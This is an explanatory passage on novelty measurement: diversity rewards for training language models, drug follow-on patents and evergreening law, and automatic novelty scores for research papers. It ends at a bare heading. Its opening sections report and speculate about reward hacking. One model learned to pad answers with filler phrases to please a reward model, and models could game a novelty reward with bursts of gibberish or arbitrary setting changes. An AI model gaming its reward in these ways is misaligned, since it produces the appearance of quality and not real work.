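The gate depends on ratings from a reward model, which tended to favour long-winded responses. A version of MoDA trained from another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model...". Removing these phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied responses, from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14. The same model also switched languages so often that the researchers had to make the penalty for it at least a hundred times larger, but a penalty like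 this only addresses a problem that someone has already noticed.

The gate didn't always preserve quality either. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised its diversity on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

### A frozen reference model

The methods above compare a response with others from the model in training, so the reference pool changes as the model learns. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed reference, a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning. They argue that if the current model supplied the comparison, the target would drift towards whatever the model already did well, and the reward would gradually stop encouraging variety.

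They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on hard maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model carry out longer calculations, but it tested hypotheses 70% less often and abandoned failed approaches 80% less often. The novelty reward was meant to preserve these two behaviours. It takes the 100 tokens in a response that the frozen model rates least likely and averages how unlikely they are. A correct response gets more reward if its average is high compared with other correct responses to the same puzzle, and less if it is low. Wrong responses get no novelty reward.

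On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 competition-level problems, the share solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 29% with ordinary training to 36% with the novelty reward. Accuracy on a single try hardly changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%. The 7-point difference could be due to chance. Both models solved 20 of the problems, while 16 were solved only with the novelty reward and 9 only without it. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time.

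The novelty reward also lowered accuracy on two of the four types of puzzle used for training, from 79.5% to 46.0% on one and from 57.0% to 47.0% on the other. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on a third type and changed little on the fourth.

Freezing the reference keeps the measure stable but doesn't make it a measure of contribution. Responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, and only 100 of those, or 0.4% of the text, count toward the score. A short burst of gibberish in an otherwise ordinary solution could therefore score well, although the extra reward is capped at 0.2. Because the reference is frozen, an unusual method also still counts as surprising after the model has used it thousands of times. The model could settle into a new routine that still scores as original.

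### Comparing content feature by feature

All these methods depend on a score that should change when the content changes and stay about the same when only the wording does. *GENIE* (2026) describes a direct test of this for creative writing. The researchers made two kinds of altered copies of stories written by language models. For the first kind, a model changed a single feature, such as the setting, and left as much of the rest alone as possible. For the second, it paraphrased the story and kept all the content.

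Existing measures of novelty, diversity and creativity did poorly by this standard. The researchers say these measures track either wording or other properties that only sometimes accompany novelty. A reward based on such a measure could encourage a model to paraphrase itself.

The researchers propose a measure, also called GENIE, that compares stories by their answers to the same questions. A language model writes questions for each prompt, about 17 on average, and assigns each one to a feature: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style. Another model answers the questions for each story and rates how similar the answers are to those from a pool of other stories. For one question,

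novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the stories in the pool

A feature's score is the average of the novelty scores for its questions. Suppose one question asks where a story takes place, and the answer is a lighthouse. The pool contains four stories, two set in lighthouses, one on a ship and one in a city. If their similarities to the new story's setting are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the novelty for that question is the average of one minus each similarity, (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or about 0.38. Calling the lighthouse a beacon tower shouldn't change the result, but moving the story to a coal mine should.

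The test used a pool of 3,404 stories that 21 models wrote for 50 prompts. GENIE detected the changes to individual features and showed no significant difference on any feature after paraphrasing. Keeping the features separate also shows which parts of a story are novel, for example when it has an unusual setting but a familiar plot.

The measure relies heavily on language models, whose judgements are imperfect. When people checked the similarity ratings, their agreement with the rating model was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with one another was 0.59. GENIE also needs a separate quality check, because incoherent stories can look highly novel. The researchers removed these stories before scoring and left out answers such as "unspecified" so that a story couldn't gain by being vague.

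GENIE is designed not to measure how good a story is, so it would be risky as the only training reward, even with the coherence filter. A model could learn to move every story to an arbitrary new setting, which would be a real change of content but might not make the story any better for the reader.

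## Follow-on drug patents and the legal tests of invention

Patent examiners also compare new items with earlier material, but they apply two separate tests. An invention must be novel, meaning it differs from what came before, and non-obvious, meaning the difference was more than a routine step. Drug patents are a good place to see how well these tests work, because companies often patent new forms, doses, uses and devices for a successful drug, and researchers have counted those patents and measured some of their effects.

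### Novelty and non-obviousness

The reference pool, which patent lawyers call prior art, includes earlier patents, publications, products on sale and public uses. The examiner compares it with the patent's claims, the sentences that define what the owner can stop others from making, using or selling. A claim fails for lack of novelty only if a single earlier source discloses every element of it.

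An invention can fail the novelty test even if the earlier source doesn't use the same words or mention the invention at all. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) describes a case about the allergy drug Claritin. Its maker, Schering, held a later patent on a substance that the body produces after a patient takes the drug. Nobody knew about the substance when Schering filed the earlier patent, so a text-matching program would have classified it as new. The court still held that it wasn't new, because anyone who followed the earlier patent and took Claritin would have produced it.

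To judge non-obviousness, the examiner may combine several sources. A claim fails if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention as a whole obvious from them together. The applicant can reply with evidence such as unexpected results, on the reasoning that a step with a surprising outcome was probably not routine. Some evaluators of research questions have borrowed the term "non-obviousness" for one of their ratings.

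A new salt of a known drug shows the difference between the tests. Many drugs are bases that chemists combine with an acid to make a solid suitable for tablets. Pfizer's blood-pressure drug amlodipine was already known, and an earlier patent named its maleate salt as the preferred form. Maleate tablets were unstable and stuck to the machinery, so Pfizer switched to another salt, besylate, and patented that. A generic manufacturer challenged the patent in *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007). In simplified form, the comparison looks like this:

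| Element of the claim | Earlier amlodipine patent | 1977 review of drug salts |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | Yes | No |
| As a besylate salt | No, it names other salts | Yes, for drugs in general |
| In a tablet | Yes | Not needed |

Neither source contains all three elements, so the claim is novel. The earlier patent covered acceptable salts in general, but disclosing a broad category doesn't usually count as disclosing every member of it.

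The court found the claim obvious. The review listed 53 acid components already used in approved drugs, including besylate. The court found that a chemist whose tablets were sticky and unstable would have had good reason to try other salts from the list, and could reasonably have expected one to work. Pfizer pointed to besylate's good combination of properties, but the court was not persuaded that these were unexpected, and thought the case for obviousness was strong enough to outweigh them even if they were.

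By contrast, in 2008 the court upheld a patent on the blood thinner clopidogrel, sold as Plavix. Earlier patents disclosed a mixture of two mirror-image molecules. When Sanofi's chemists separated them, they found that one had all the useful activity and almost none of the toxicity. The disputed patent covered a salt of that molecule, and the court accepted that nobody could have predicted the chemists' result.

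Non-obviousness is therefore a better test than difference alone, but it measures surprise more than contribution. The besylate tablet failed the test even though it was an improvement. Durvasula and Ouellette point out that US law also allows patents on inventions that are no better than existing technology, or even worse.

Examiners could hardly test a drug's benefit to patients even if they wanted to, because companies apply for patents too early. Durvasula and Ouellette had trial dates for 364 drugs, and for all but six the company filed at least one patent application before clinical trials began. The average gap was 26 months. Waiting is risky for the applicant, because even a published plan for a trial can become prior art. In one case an applicant lost a claim to using a drug against stroke because an earlier publication had described the design of a trial to test that use. The trial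 later succeeded, but its results came too late to save the claim.

### What evergreening means

Critics use the term evergreening for obtaining later patents on a drug to keep competitors out after the first patent expires. Companies call it life-cycle management. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a patent from a separate application filed ten years after the first can expire ten years after the first patent does.

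*Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA*, by Teng, Tu and colleagues (2026), sorts drug patents into three kinds. Primary patents cover the active ingredient. Secondary patents cover other aspects of the drug, such as a salt, a slow-release tablet, a dose or its use to treat another disease. Tertiary patents cover the device that delivers the drug, such as an inhaler or injector pen.

A follow-on patent covers only its own feature, but it can delay a generic copy of the whole product. Companies list patents on conventional drugs in the Orange Book, a register kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't check whether the patents belong there. A generic manufacturer must either challenge each relevant patent or wait for it to expire. If the brand-name company sues over a listed patent, the FDA must usually delay approval for up to 30 months.

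*May your drug price be evergreen* (Feldman, 2018) was the first comprehensive count of the practice. It covered all drugs on the US market between 2005 and 2015 and looked for every case in which a company added a patent or another form of exclusivity. Of the drugs associated with new patents, 78% were existing drugs. Most companies that extended a drug's protection once did so again.

The 78% figure shows that follow-on patenting is common, but it is a poor measure of the patents' value. Drugs already on the market far outnumber new ones approved in any year, so existing drugs could account for most added patents even if every addition were worthwhile. A count of added patents also can't show how many delayed a generic.

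### Patents on inhalers and injector pens

Teng and colleagues looked at a narrower group in more detail. They classified every Orange Book patent on drugs approved from 1986 to 2023 and found 331 products with at least one device patent. These products had 3,241 patent listings:

| Kind of patent | Listings | Share | Filed after FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (active ingredient) | 137 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
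| Secondary (other features of the medicine) | 1,353 | 41.7% | 27.1% |
| Tertiary (delivery device) | 1,751 | 54.0% | 28.0% |

Companies often listed the same device patent for several products, so the 1,751 listings represent 965 different patents. "Device" is used broadly and includes technologies such as sustained-release polymers in tablets.

For 180 products, device patents were due to expire after all other patents. The median extension for these products was 7.5 years, and the middle half of the extensions ranged from 2.8 to 13.9 years. The median for all 331 products would be much lower, since the other 151 had no extension.

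Of the 1,751 device listings, 1,047 (59.8%) had no claim that mentioned the active ingredient. However, most of the extra time in the 7.5-year extensions came from device patents that did mention it. In 101 of the 180 products, the last patent to expire mentioned the ingredient, and the median extension was 9.6 years. In the other 79, patents that didn't mention it added a median of 4.3 years.

When a device patent doesn't claim the drug's active ingredient, the problem is mainly legal, because companies may list only patents that claim the drug or a method of using it. A court ruled in 2020 that a patent on the drive mechanism of an insulin pen, Lantus SoloStar, did not belong in the register, and another reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about several patents on the asthma inhaler ProAir HFA. Such devices can still be useful. A dose counter, for example, can help patients whatever drug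 the inhaler contains.

Expiry dates can overstate how long a monopoly lasts, because generic manufacturers sometimes defeat patents in court. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the dates when generics actually arrived. Median exclusivity across all the products fell only from 17.6 to 16.5 years, and device patents still extended exclusivity for 171 of them. But many of the patents have not yet expired, so some generics may still arrive early. Inhalers and injectors are also hard to copy, which could keep competitors away even without a patent.

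The Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, paid for the work. One of the researchers had been an expert witness in litigation against inhaler manufacturers, and another had consulted for purchasers of two other drugs.

### Biologics

Follow-on patents are even more common on biologics, which are medicines derived from living organisms. Biologics account for about 2% of US prescriptions but nearly half of net drug spending. Frakes and Wasserman (2026), in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs*, built a database of patents on all 515 therapeutic biologics approved in the United States by January 2025. The official register listed fewer than 4% of the relevant patents, so a researcher spent two years searching patent texts for the rest.

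Biologics had an average of 22.8 patents or pending applications each, compared with 3.8 patents for conventional small-molecule drugs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Orange Book leaves out manufacturing patents, but excluding the average of 5.7 manufacturing patents per biologic still leaves about 17. The average biologic patent expires 12.8 years after the first patent on the same drug, compared with 4.5 years for small-molecule drugs.

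Many of these patents add to a portfolio without extending how long its protection lasts. About 55% came from continuation applications, which reuse the description in an earlier application and produce patents that expire at the same time as the original. Critics call a dense set of overlapping patents a thicket. The owner of a thicket can lose several patents in court and still use the rest to keep a competitor out.

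Thickets also reveal a gap in the obviousness test. If an examiner finds that a claim is only an obvious variation on the applicant's own earlier patent, the applicant can file a terminal disclaimer, a promise that the new patent will expire with the old one. The patent office then grants the new patent, and a competitor still has to defeat it separately. Frakes and Wasserman found terminal disclaimers on 31% of the biologic patents, which suggests that these patents may represent trivial advances.

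None of this shows why companies file so many patents, since a complicated drug might involve many inventions. In *Strategic Patenting*, a 2025 working paper, Frakes and Wasserman studied how companies' patenting responded after Congress created a faster route to approval in 2010 for biosimilars, the near-copies that compete with biologics. They concluded that a desire to block these competitors drove much of the patenting. The timing of later patents also suggested deliberate attempts to extend protection.

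Earlier competition would lower prices, but it would also lower the profits that pay for new drugs. The two researchers don't know which effect is larger, so they don't say that the patents do more harm than good.

### What one more patent does

Simply comparing drugs with more and fewer patents can't show how long an extra patent delays generics, because companies patent their most profitable drugs most heavily, and generic manufacturers are also keenest to copy those drugs. Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, addressed this problem by using the fact that some patent examiners grant more applications than others. An application that happens to reach a lenient examiner is more likely to succeed, for reasons that should have nothing to do with the drug's market.

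A follow-on application was 5.7 percentage points more likely to succeed with an examiner whose average grant rate was 10 points higher, so applications of similar merit can get different decisions depending on who examines them.

Gupta estimated that each follow-on patent granted in this way delayed the first generic by 10.6 months. Drugs with follow-on applications had an average of 3.4 such patents before a generic arrived, so

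10.6 × 3.4 ≈ 36 months

That is 22% of those drugs' average monopoly period of 13.4 years. The multiplication assumes that a fourth patent adds as much time as the first, which may not be true.

Gupta scored how much each drug's molecular structure differed from earlier ones, and drugs with more novel structures tended to get longer extensions. But the extra profits led to very little additional drug development. Gupta roughly estimated that monopoly prices cost consumers $3.6 billion to $12.2 billion per new molecule approved, substantially more than developing one costs. This estimate depends on assumptions about prices and how companies respond to profits, so it is less reliable than the 10.6-month estimate.

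### The case for follow-on patents

The law professor Erika Lietzan objects to the concept of evergreening. In *The "Evergreening" Metaphor in Intellectual Property Scholarship* (2019), Lietzan argues that scholars have not documented the problem their proposals are supposed to solve, and that constant use of the metaphor may hide this. In a shorter version, Lietzan (2020) argues that the critics really want a rule that a company should not profit from exclusive rights to an innovation that grew out of its own earlier one. Lietzan calls this a radical proposal that needs more debate.

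The objection has some merit. A patent on a once-daily tablet doesn't revive the expired patent on the twice-daily one, so in principle a generic manufacturer can copy the older tablet. But the company may persuade doctors to switch patients to the new version before the old one faces competition, a tactic critics call product hopping. Generics of the old tablet then enter a much smaller market.

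According to a summary by Ring, Lietzan and the economist Kristina Acri accept that the usual data on follow-on patents are largely accurate but deny that those data support the proposed reforms. They want researchers to report when drugs face generic competition. Emily Michiko Morris and Joshua Kresh (2024) make a similar distinction between nominal patent life, which runs until the patents expire, and effective patent life, which ends when a generic enters the market. Frakes and Wasserman cite Morris and Kresh for an average effective life of 13 to 14 years for small-molecule drugs, well short of the 20-year patent term.

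The US patent office's *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study* of June 2024 also advised against relying on patent counts, which it called imprecise because patents differ greatly in scope. That warning is sound. The study found that the 25 drug products it examined had been on the market for about 3 to 16 years before generic competition began, but 25 products are too few to describe the whole market.

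Industry bodies have taken up these arguments. PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, said the patent office's report had debunked "myths" about evergreening. *Debunking Biopharmaceutical Patent Myths* (Mueller, Lake and colleagues, 2026) disputes four common criticisms, including the claim that companies use trivial changes to prolong their monopolies. The Intellectual Property Owners Association published the paper, whose authors include employees of Merck and Eli Lilly. These companies profit from longer exclusivity, just as generic manufacturers and insurers profit when it is shorter.

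Some follow-on changes clearly help patients. The HIV drug Kaletra originally came in capsules that had to be refrigerated. A tablet introduced in 2005 reduced the usual daily dose from six capsules to four tablets and needed no refrigeration, which mattered especially in hot countries where many patients had no refrigerator. Kaletra is also Gupta's example of a heavily protected drug, with 28 listed patents and a first US generic that arrived more than two and a half years after the main patent expired.

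Baqsimi, one of the products in Teng and colleagues' study, is a nasal form of glucagon, a decades-old treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Earlier emergency kits required a relative or bystander to mix a powder with liquid and inject it. The nasal form is much easier to use on someone who is unconscious. Since the active ingredient was not new, almost all of the contribution was in the formulation and the device.

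### Patents, years and benefit to patients

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. Durvasula and Ouellette compared several measures for about 780 small-molecule drugs approved between 1985 and 2014.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of patents | The median rose from 1 per drug approved in 1990 to 7 in 2014 |
| Years until all protection expires | About the same in 2012 as in 1985 |
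| Years until the FDA approves a generic | Stable, perhaps slightly shorter |
| French regulators' rating of the drug's benefit | No relation to the number of patents |

Critics can cite the rise in patents, while defenders can cite the stable time before generics arrive. Durvasula and Ouellette describe the result as an arms race, in which companies collect more patents and generic manufacturers challenge more of them. The asthma drug Singulair had one patent and no generic competition for about 14 years. The lung drug Esbriet had 20 patents that would have given it nearly 19 years of protection, but a generic arrived after eight years.

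The stable average can be consistent with Gupta's finding that each follow-on patent delays generics. If generic manufacturers have become quicker to challenge patents, exclusivity would have become shorter without the follow-on patents. The average also hides wide variation, since 60 drugs in Durvasula and Ouellette's data had more than 20 years without a generic and 121 had fewer than seven.

Gupta's averages show how much the choice of measure matters. The main protection on a new drug ended 10.9 years after launch, the first generic arrived after 13.1 years, and the last protection expired after 17.6. Follow-on patents and other protections therefore extended legal protection by 6.7 years, but the first generic arrived only 2.2 years after the main protection ended.

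The number of patents and the time to a generic don't show whether patients gained anything. The French ratings are a closer measure, but they cover only 332 of the drugs and apply to each drug as first released. Durvasula and Ouellette therefore also looked at later changes. Drugs with more patents didn't have significantly more approvals for new diseases or patient groups, but they did have more for other changes, such as a tablet in place of a capsule. Each additional patent was also associated with about 4% more clinical trials, though the trials may have led to the patents.

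These are correlations across whole portfolios, so they don't rule out valuable individual patents like those on Baqsimi. But they make it hard to argue that the growth in patent numbers is a sign of better medicine. Companies let nearly half of all Orange Book patents lapse early, although keeping one in force costs at most $14,470 in fees over its lifetime.

### India's efficacy test

India added a direct test of contribution to its patent law in 2005. Under section 3(d) of the Patents Act, a new form of a known substance is not an invention unless it enhances the substance's known efficacy. The law treats salts, crystal forms, metabolites and particle sizes as the same substance unless they differ significantly in properties related to efficacy. It also excludes the mere discovery of a new use for a known substance.

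In the leading case, *Novartis v. Union of India* (2013), India's Supreme Court refused Novartis a patent on a crystal form of imatinib mesylate, the leukaemia drug sold as Glivec. The crystals flowed better, were more stable and absorbed less moisture, but the court held that these advantages did not count because efficacy, for a medicine, means therapeutic efficacy. Novartis also showed that the body absorbed 30% more of the drug, but only in comparison with plain imatinib, not the known mesylate salt. The court said better absorption might qualify in some cases, but only with evidence that it improved treatment.

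This test rejects changes that a novelty requirement alone would allow, but it can also exclude useful ones. A tablet that needs no refrigeration might fail under the court's reading because the medicine inside works no better. The test also requires evidence that companies may not yet have, since they usually apply before clinical trials.

Section 3(d) has seldom been the only obstacle to a patent. In *Indian pharmaceutical patent prosecution*, Bhaven Sampat and Kenneth Shadlen (2018) reviewed earlier research showing that examiners rarely used it in its first years and usually had other grounds for refusal when they did. Their own study of examiners' first reports found that its use had increased sharply. Examiners still generally combined it with other objections, such as obviousness, so the number of section 3(d) objections overstates how many patents it blocks by itself. Examiners had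 also begun to use it against patents on new active ingredients, which it was not meant to cover.

### Proposals in the United States

American reformers have mostly tried to limit how many patents a company can use in court. The Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act passed the Senate unanimously in 2024 but did not become law, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It would generally let the maker of a biologic sue a competitor over no more than 20 of the patents filed more than four years after the drug's approval. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that this cap would exclude only 4.8% of the average portfolio, while a ban on using any of these later patents would exclude 37.3%.

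A separate bill from 2024 would allow a company to use only one patent from each group linked by terminal disclaimers. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would affect 31% of biologic patents, which is probably a little high because one patent in each group would remain usable. The patent office proposed a related rule the same year, under which, if a competitor defeated any claim in one patent, the owner could no longer enforce others tied to it by a terminal disclaimer. The office withdrew the proposal in December 2024, citing limited resources.

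The 2025 bill was still pending when Frakes and Wasserman published their analysis in March 2026. Teng and colleagues also reported in January that a bill that would limit companies to one patent per family of related patents was before Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

These limits would make patent thickets cheaper to challenge, but a numerical cap would count a patent on a dose counter the same as one on a life-saving new formulation. Durvasula and Ouellette propose replacing drug patents with a period of exclusivity that begins when the FDA approves a drug. Trial results are available by then, so its length could depend on how much the drug improves on existing treatments.

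### Machine-generated prior art

Anyone can try to prevent a patent by publishing the idea first, and software can publish ideas in bulk. In 2016, the artist and engineer Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a project whose software recombines passages from existing patents into millions of descriptions of supposed inventions and puts them online for anyone to use. Most of the descriptions make little sense, but Reben hoped that some would stop companies from patenting obvious ideas.

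If novelty depended only on matching words, a large enough collection of such texts could block almost anything. Patent law prevents this by requiring that a source used to defeat novelty enable the invention, meaning that a skilled person could make it from the description without undue experimentation. A sentence that names a room-temperature superconductor doesn't do this, because no reader could make one from it. The public must also have had reasonable access to the source, so a sentence buried among millions of unsorted pages may not qualify.

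Enablement offers much less protection to routine variations, because a skilled person needs few instructions to make them. A program that combined 1,000 known drug bases with the 53 acid components in the salt review would list

1,000 × 53 = 53,000 salts

Some of these salts would not form, but chemists could make many others by standard methods. A published list might defeat the novelty of a later claim to one of them, even if nobody had made the salt or knew whether it was useful. Many such claims would probably fail for obviousness anyway, as Pfizer's did. Cases like clopidogrel are more worrying, because the molecule was easy to name but its advantages were a surprise. A machine-made list could name such a molecule without revealing its advantages, and a company might then have less reason to pay for the trials that would establish them. The list would block a patent only if a skilled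 chemist could have made the molecule at the time, but nobody would need to have known what it was good for.

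## Automatic novelty scores for research papers

An automatic novelty score rates how new a research paper or idea is by comparing it with earlier papers. Reviewers could use these scores to find work they had missed, and AI research systems already use them to decide which of their ideas to pursue. Patent examiners judge separately whether an invention is new and whether it was obvious. Most automatic methods give only one score, so their usefulness depends on what raises or lowers it.

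### Distance from the nearest paper

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, trained a model on the titles and abstracts of 23 million scientific papers. It represents each word by 300 numbers, and the average over a paper's words is the paper's embedding. The strictest version of their score is the distance to the most similar earlier paper:

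novelty = smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity) over all earlier papers

If the three closest papers have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the novelty score is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The score depends only on the closest paper, so removing the other two from the pool would not change it.

To find out what the score measures, the researchers asked scientists to rate one of their own recent papers, and analysed 754 replies. Scientists whose papers scored higher were more likely to report discovering or identifying something, such as a substance or a phenomenon. The score was almost unrelated to new explanations, and had a weak negative relation to new methods and materials. Yin and colleagues suggest that a discovery often comes with a new word or short phrase, while an explanation combines several pieces of knowledge. A new theory written in familiar vocabulary could therefore score low.

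### Crowded and sparse fields

A distance of 0.10 may be unusual in a crowded field and ordinary in a sparse one. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, deal with this by comparing a paper with its neighbours. Their score, relative neighbour density, has two steps:

spread = average cosine distance to the 50 nearest papers

novelty = percentage of the 100 nearest papers whose own spread is no larger

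A paper with a spread of 0.30 scores 82 if 82 of its 100 nearest neighbours have a spread of 0.30 or less. In a field where papers lie further apart, a paper with the same spread might score only 20.

The researchers tested the score without asking experts for ratings. They labelled 80 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference as novel because the conference's chairs had praised their novelty, and labelled the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2020 as not novel. A randomly chosen "novel" paper outscored a randomly chosen "non-novel" one 82% of the time. When they mixed in papers from a medical journal, the figure was 80%, against 60% for the best alternative.

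The labels are odd, because many highly cited papers were very novel when they appeared. Wang and colleagues reason that related work has since followed, so the ideas in those papers are no longer novel. That is reasonable for judging an idea proposed now, but the test mainly shows that the score can separate recent papers from famous older ones, which is easier than identifying which recent papers are novel.

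### Claim-by-claim comparison

Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *NovAScore*, compare individual claims. A language model splits a document into short claims and finds up to five similar claims from earlier documents for each. It then checks whether the earlier claims, taken together, imply the new one. If they don't, the claim counts as new. Claims that also belong in a summary of the document count as important and get full weight, while minor ones get a weight w:

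score = (new important claims + w × new minor claims) / all claims

w = (p − 0.5)³ + 0.7, up to a maximum of 1

Here p is the share of claims that are important, and the researchers used these constants for one of their datasets. If 4 of a document's 10 claims are important, w is about 0.70. If three of the important claims and two of the minor ones are new, the score is (3 + 0.70 × 2)/10 = 0.44.

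This method can recognise that a document's claims are all old, even if they come from ten different sources. Ai and colleagues tested it on news articles, where its scores correlated with human labels at 0.63 on one dataset and 0.48 on another. Research claims may be harder to match, since two papers can describe the same method in very different terms.

A newer score compares the parts of an idea separately but uses embeddings to do it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, trained one embedding model for research problems, one for methods and one for findings. A language model breaks an idea into steps, and the program finds the closest earlier match for each:

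novelty = 1 − weighted average of the closest similarities

The score gives more weight to steps that connect many others. If the closest matches to the problem, method and findings have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, and the method counts double, the novelty is 1 − (0.9 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.43. The separate similarities also show that the method is the most unusual part. Across 93 research ideas, the score had a correlation of 0.37 with experts' novelty ratings. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.18 and 0.53.

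### Checks that search the literature

AI research systems often use a language model to search for related papers and check whether an idea is new. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, turns each idea into queries for the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. It reads the results and searches again until it decides whether the idea is new or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

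In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), Shahid, Radensky and colleagues point out that a keyword search can miss a relevant paper that uses different words. They cite an independent evaluation in which the AI Scientist classified micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent as novel, although it is a well-established way of training models.

Their own checker also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea. It shortens the list with embeddings, then uses a language model to rank the remaining passages by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. They report about 13% higher agreement with experts than existing approaches, but the test set contained only 32 ideas. Their definition of novelty is also broad. An idea qualifies if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies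 them to a new field. Under that definition, a standard method applied to a new field is novel even if nobody learns anything from the result.

OpenNovelty (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter about evidence. A language model identifies up to three contributions that a paper claims, writes search queries for them, and compares the paper with the full text of up to 10 earlier papers per contribution. The model can reject a claim of novelty only by quoting matching passages from both papers. A separate program checks that the quotes exist, and if they don't, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

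Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed overlap. They warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting paper. The system can't compare equations reliably or read figures and tables. Authors could also make the search less effective by using vague terms or leaving out links to earlier work. The team published reports on more than 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, but had not yet compared the system's verdicts with reviewers' verdicts.

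### Keeping the paper and changing the pool

Novelty scores are hard to test because there is no set of papers whose true novelty is known. Liu and Zhai therefore keep each paper fixed, change the reference pool, and check whether the paper's score moves in the right direction. A paper should score as less novel once the pool contains a copy of it, so nobody has to judge how novel the paper is to run the test.

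They applied this idea to 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, such as drug discovery and code generation. The normal pool for a paper consists of earlier papers from the same area. Their three requirements for a novelty score, which they call axioms, lead to these tests:

- Redundancy: add a copy of the paper, a paraphrase or some of its claims to the pool. The score should fall.
- Relevance: replace the pool with papers from another field, or remove the papers that the tested paper cites. The score should rise.
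- Temporality: replace older papers in the pool with newer ones. The score should fall, because the newer papers are more likely to contain the same ideas.

A score passes only if it changes in the right direction, so no change counts as a failure. A score that changed at random would pass about half the time, and one that rarely changes can pass much less often.

The planted-claims test is the most informative because it reproduces a common kind of weak paper, one whose parts are already known but scattered. For example, a paper might make eight claims about detecting potholes from the vibrations of a phone in a moving car. A language model rewords two of the claims, and the researchers add one to the abstract of the most similar earlier paper and the other to the abstract of the second most similar. A quarter of the paper's claims are now old, so its score should fall. In the full version,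 the researchers spread all eight claims across eight earlier papers, one in each. For comparison, they also put all eight into a single earlier paper.

### What the scores detected

The table gives the percentage of papers for which each score changed in the right direction. The AI Scientist's figures cover only three of the ten areas, because its searches were expensive. RAG-Novelty has a language model rate a paper from 1 to 10, using its title, its abstract and a summary of similar papers.

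| Score | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of claims planted | Pool from a distant field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
| Relative neighbour density | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| NovaScore | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| AI Scientist judge | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| AutoResearchClaw's word-based check | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% |

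The 100% for minimum distance and exact copies follows from the formula, because a paper's distance from its own copy is zero. The 99% for paraphrases is a real achievement, and the score takes little compute because it needs no language model to judge each paper.

A measure can pass the copy test even if the score changes only slightly. Suppose a paper's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours is 0.30, and the 50th is at a distance of 0.35. An exact copy, at distance 0, replaces the 50th neighbour, so the average falls by only 0.35/50, to 0.293. Relative neighbour density could therefore pass the test and still give the paper a high score, and a journal that rejected papers below a fixed threshold might not catch the copy.

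The average scores show why planted claims are harder to detect:

| Pool | Minimum distance | NovaScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.230 | 0.642 |
| A quarter of the claims, in separate papers | 0.211 | 0.617 |
| All the claims, in separate papers | 0.206 | 0.593 |
| All the claims, in one paper | 0.187 | 0.594 |

Once a quarter of the claims were in the pool, adding the rest lowered the average minimum distance by only 0.005. Most of those claims went into papers other than the closest one, where they do not affect this score. A paper with nothing new could keep about 90% of its original score if its claims came from different papers. When Liu and Zhai planted another paper's claims in the same places, the average did not change, so editing the abstracts did not cause the drops.

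NovaScore fell by the same amount whether the claims were in one paper or many, as a claim-based score should. But it was unreliable for individual papers. With a quarter of the claims planted, it fell for 43% of papers, rose for 25% and stayed the same for the rest. The researchers ran it with GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, while Ai and colleagues had used GPT-4o. A stronger model might do better.

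RAG-Novelty gave a paper the same rating in 53% of cases after an exact copy was added to the comparison pool. The version tested summarizes similar papers as just two numbers, their average similarity and average publication date, so the language model can't detect that one of them is identical to the paper it is rating.

Another method ranks papers through a tournament in which a language model repeatedly picks the better of two. A paper's rank fell in 64–72% of cases when a copy of it entered the tournament, but it also fell in 66–77% of cases when an unrelated paper entered, so the drop doesn't show that the method detected the copy. The model is asked which paper a conference accepted, and the prompt doesn't mention novelty.

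Of the systems tested, OpenNovelty did best on scattered claims. It gives written verdicts, so the researchers checked whether it identified the planted material as earlier work. In tests on 50 papers in each of two areas, it identified all exact copies, 96–100% of paraphrases and 76–78% of the sets of scattered claims. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because naming a source is a different task from lowering a score.

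OpenNovelty produced no false alarms on 99 controls with nothing planted, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 3%. It also judged 12% of the contributions in the controls to be refuted by ordinary papers in the pool, and the test doesn't show how many of those judgements were right. It used about half a million tokens per paper, the most of any system in the study.

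### Cited papers and later papers

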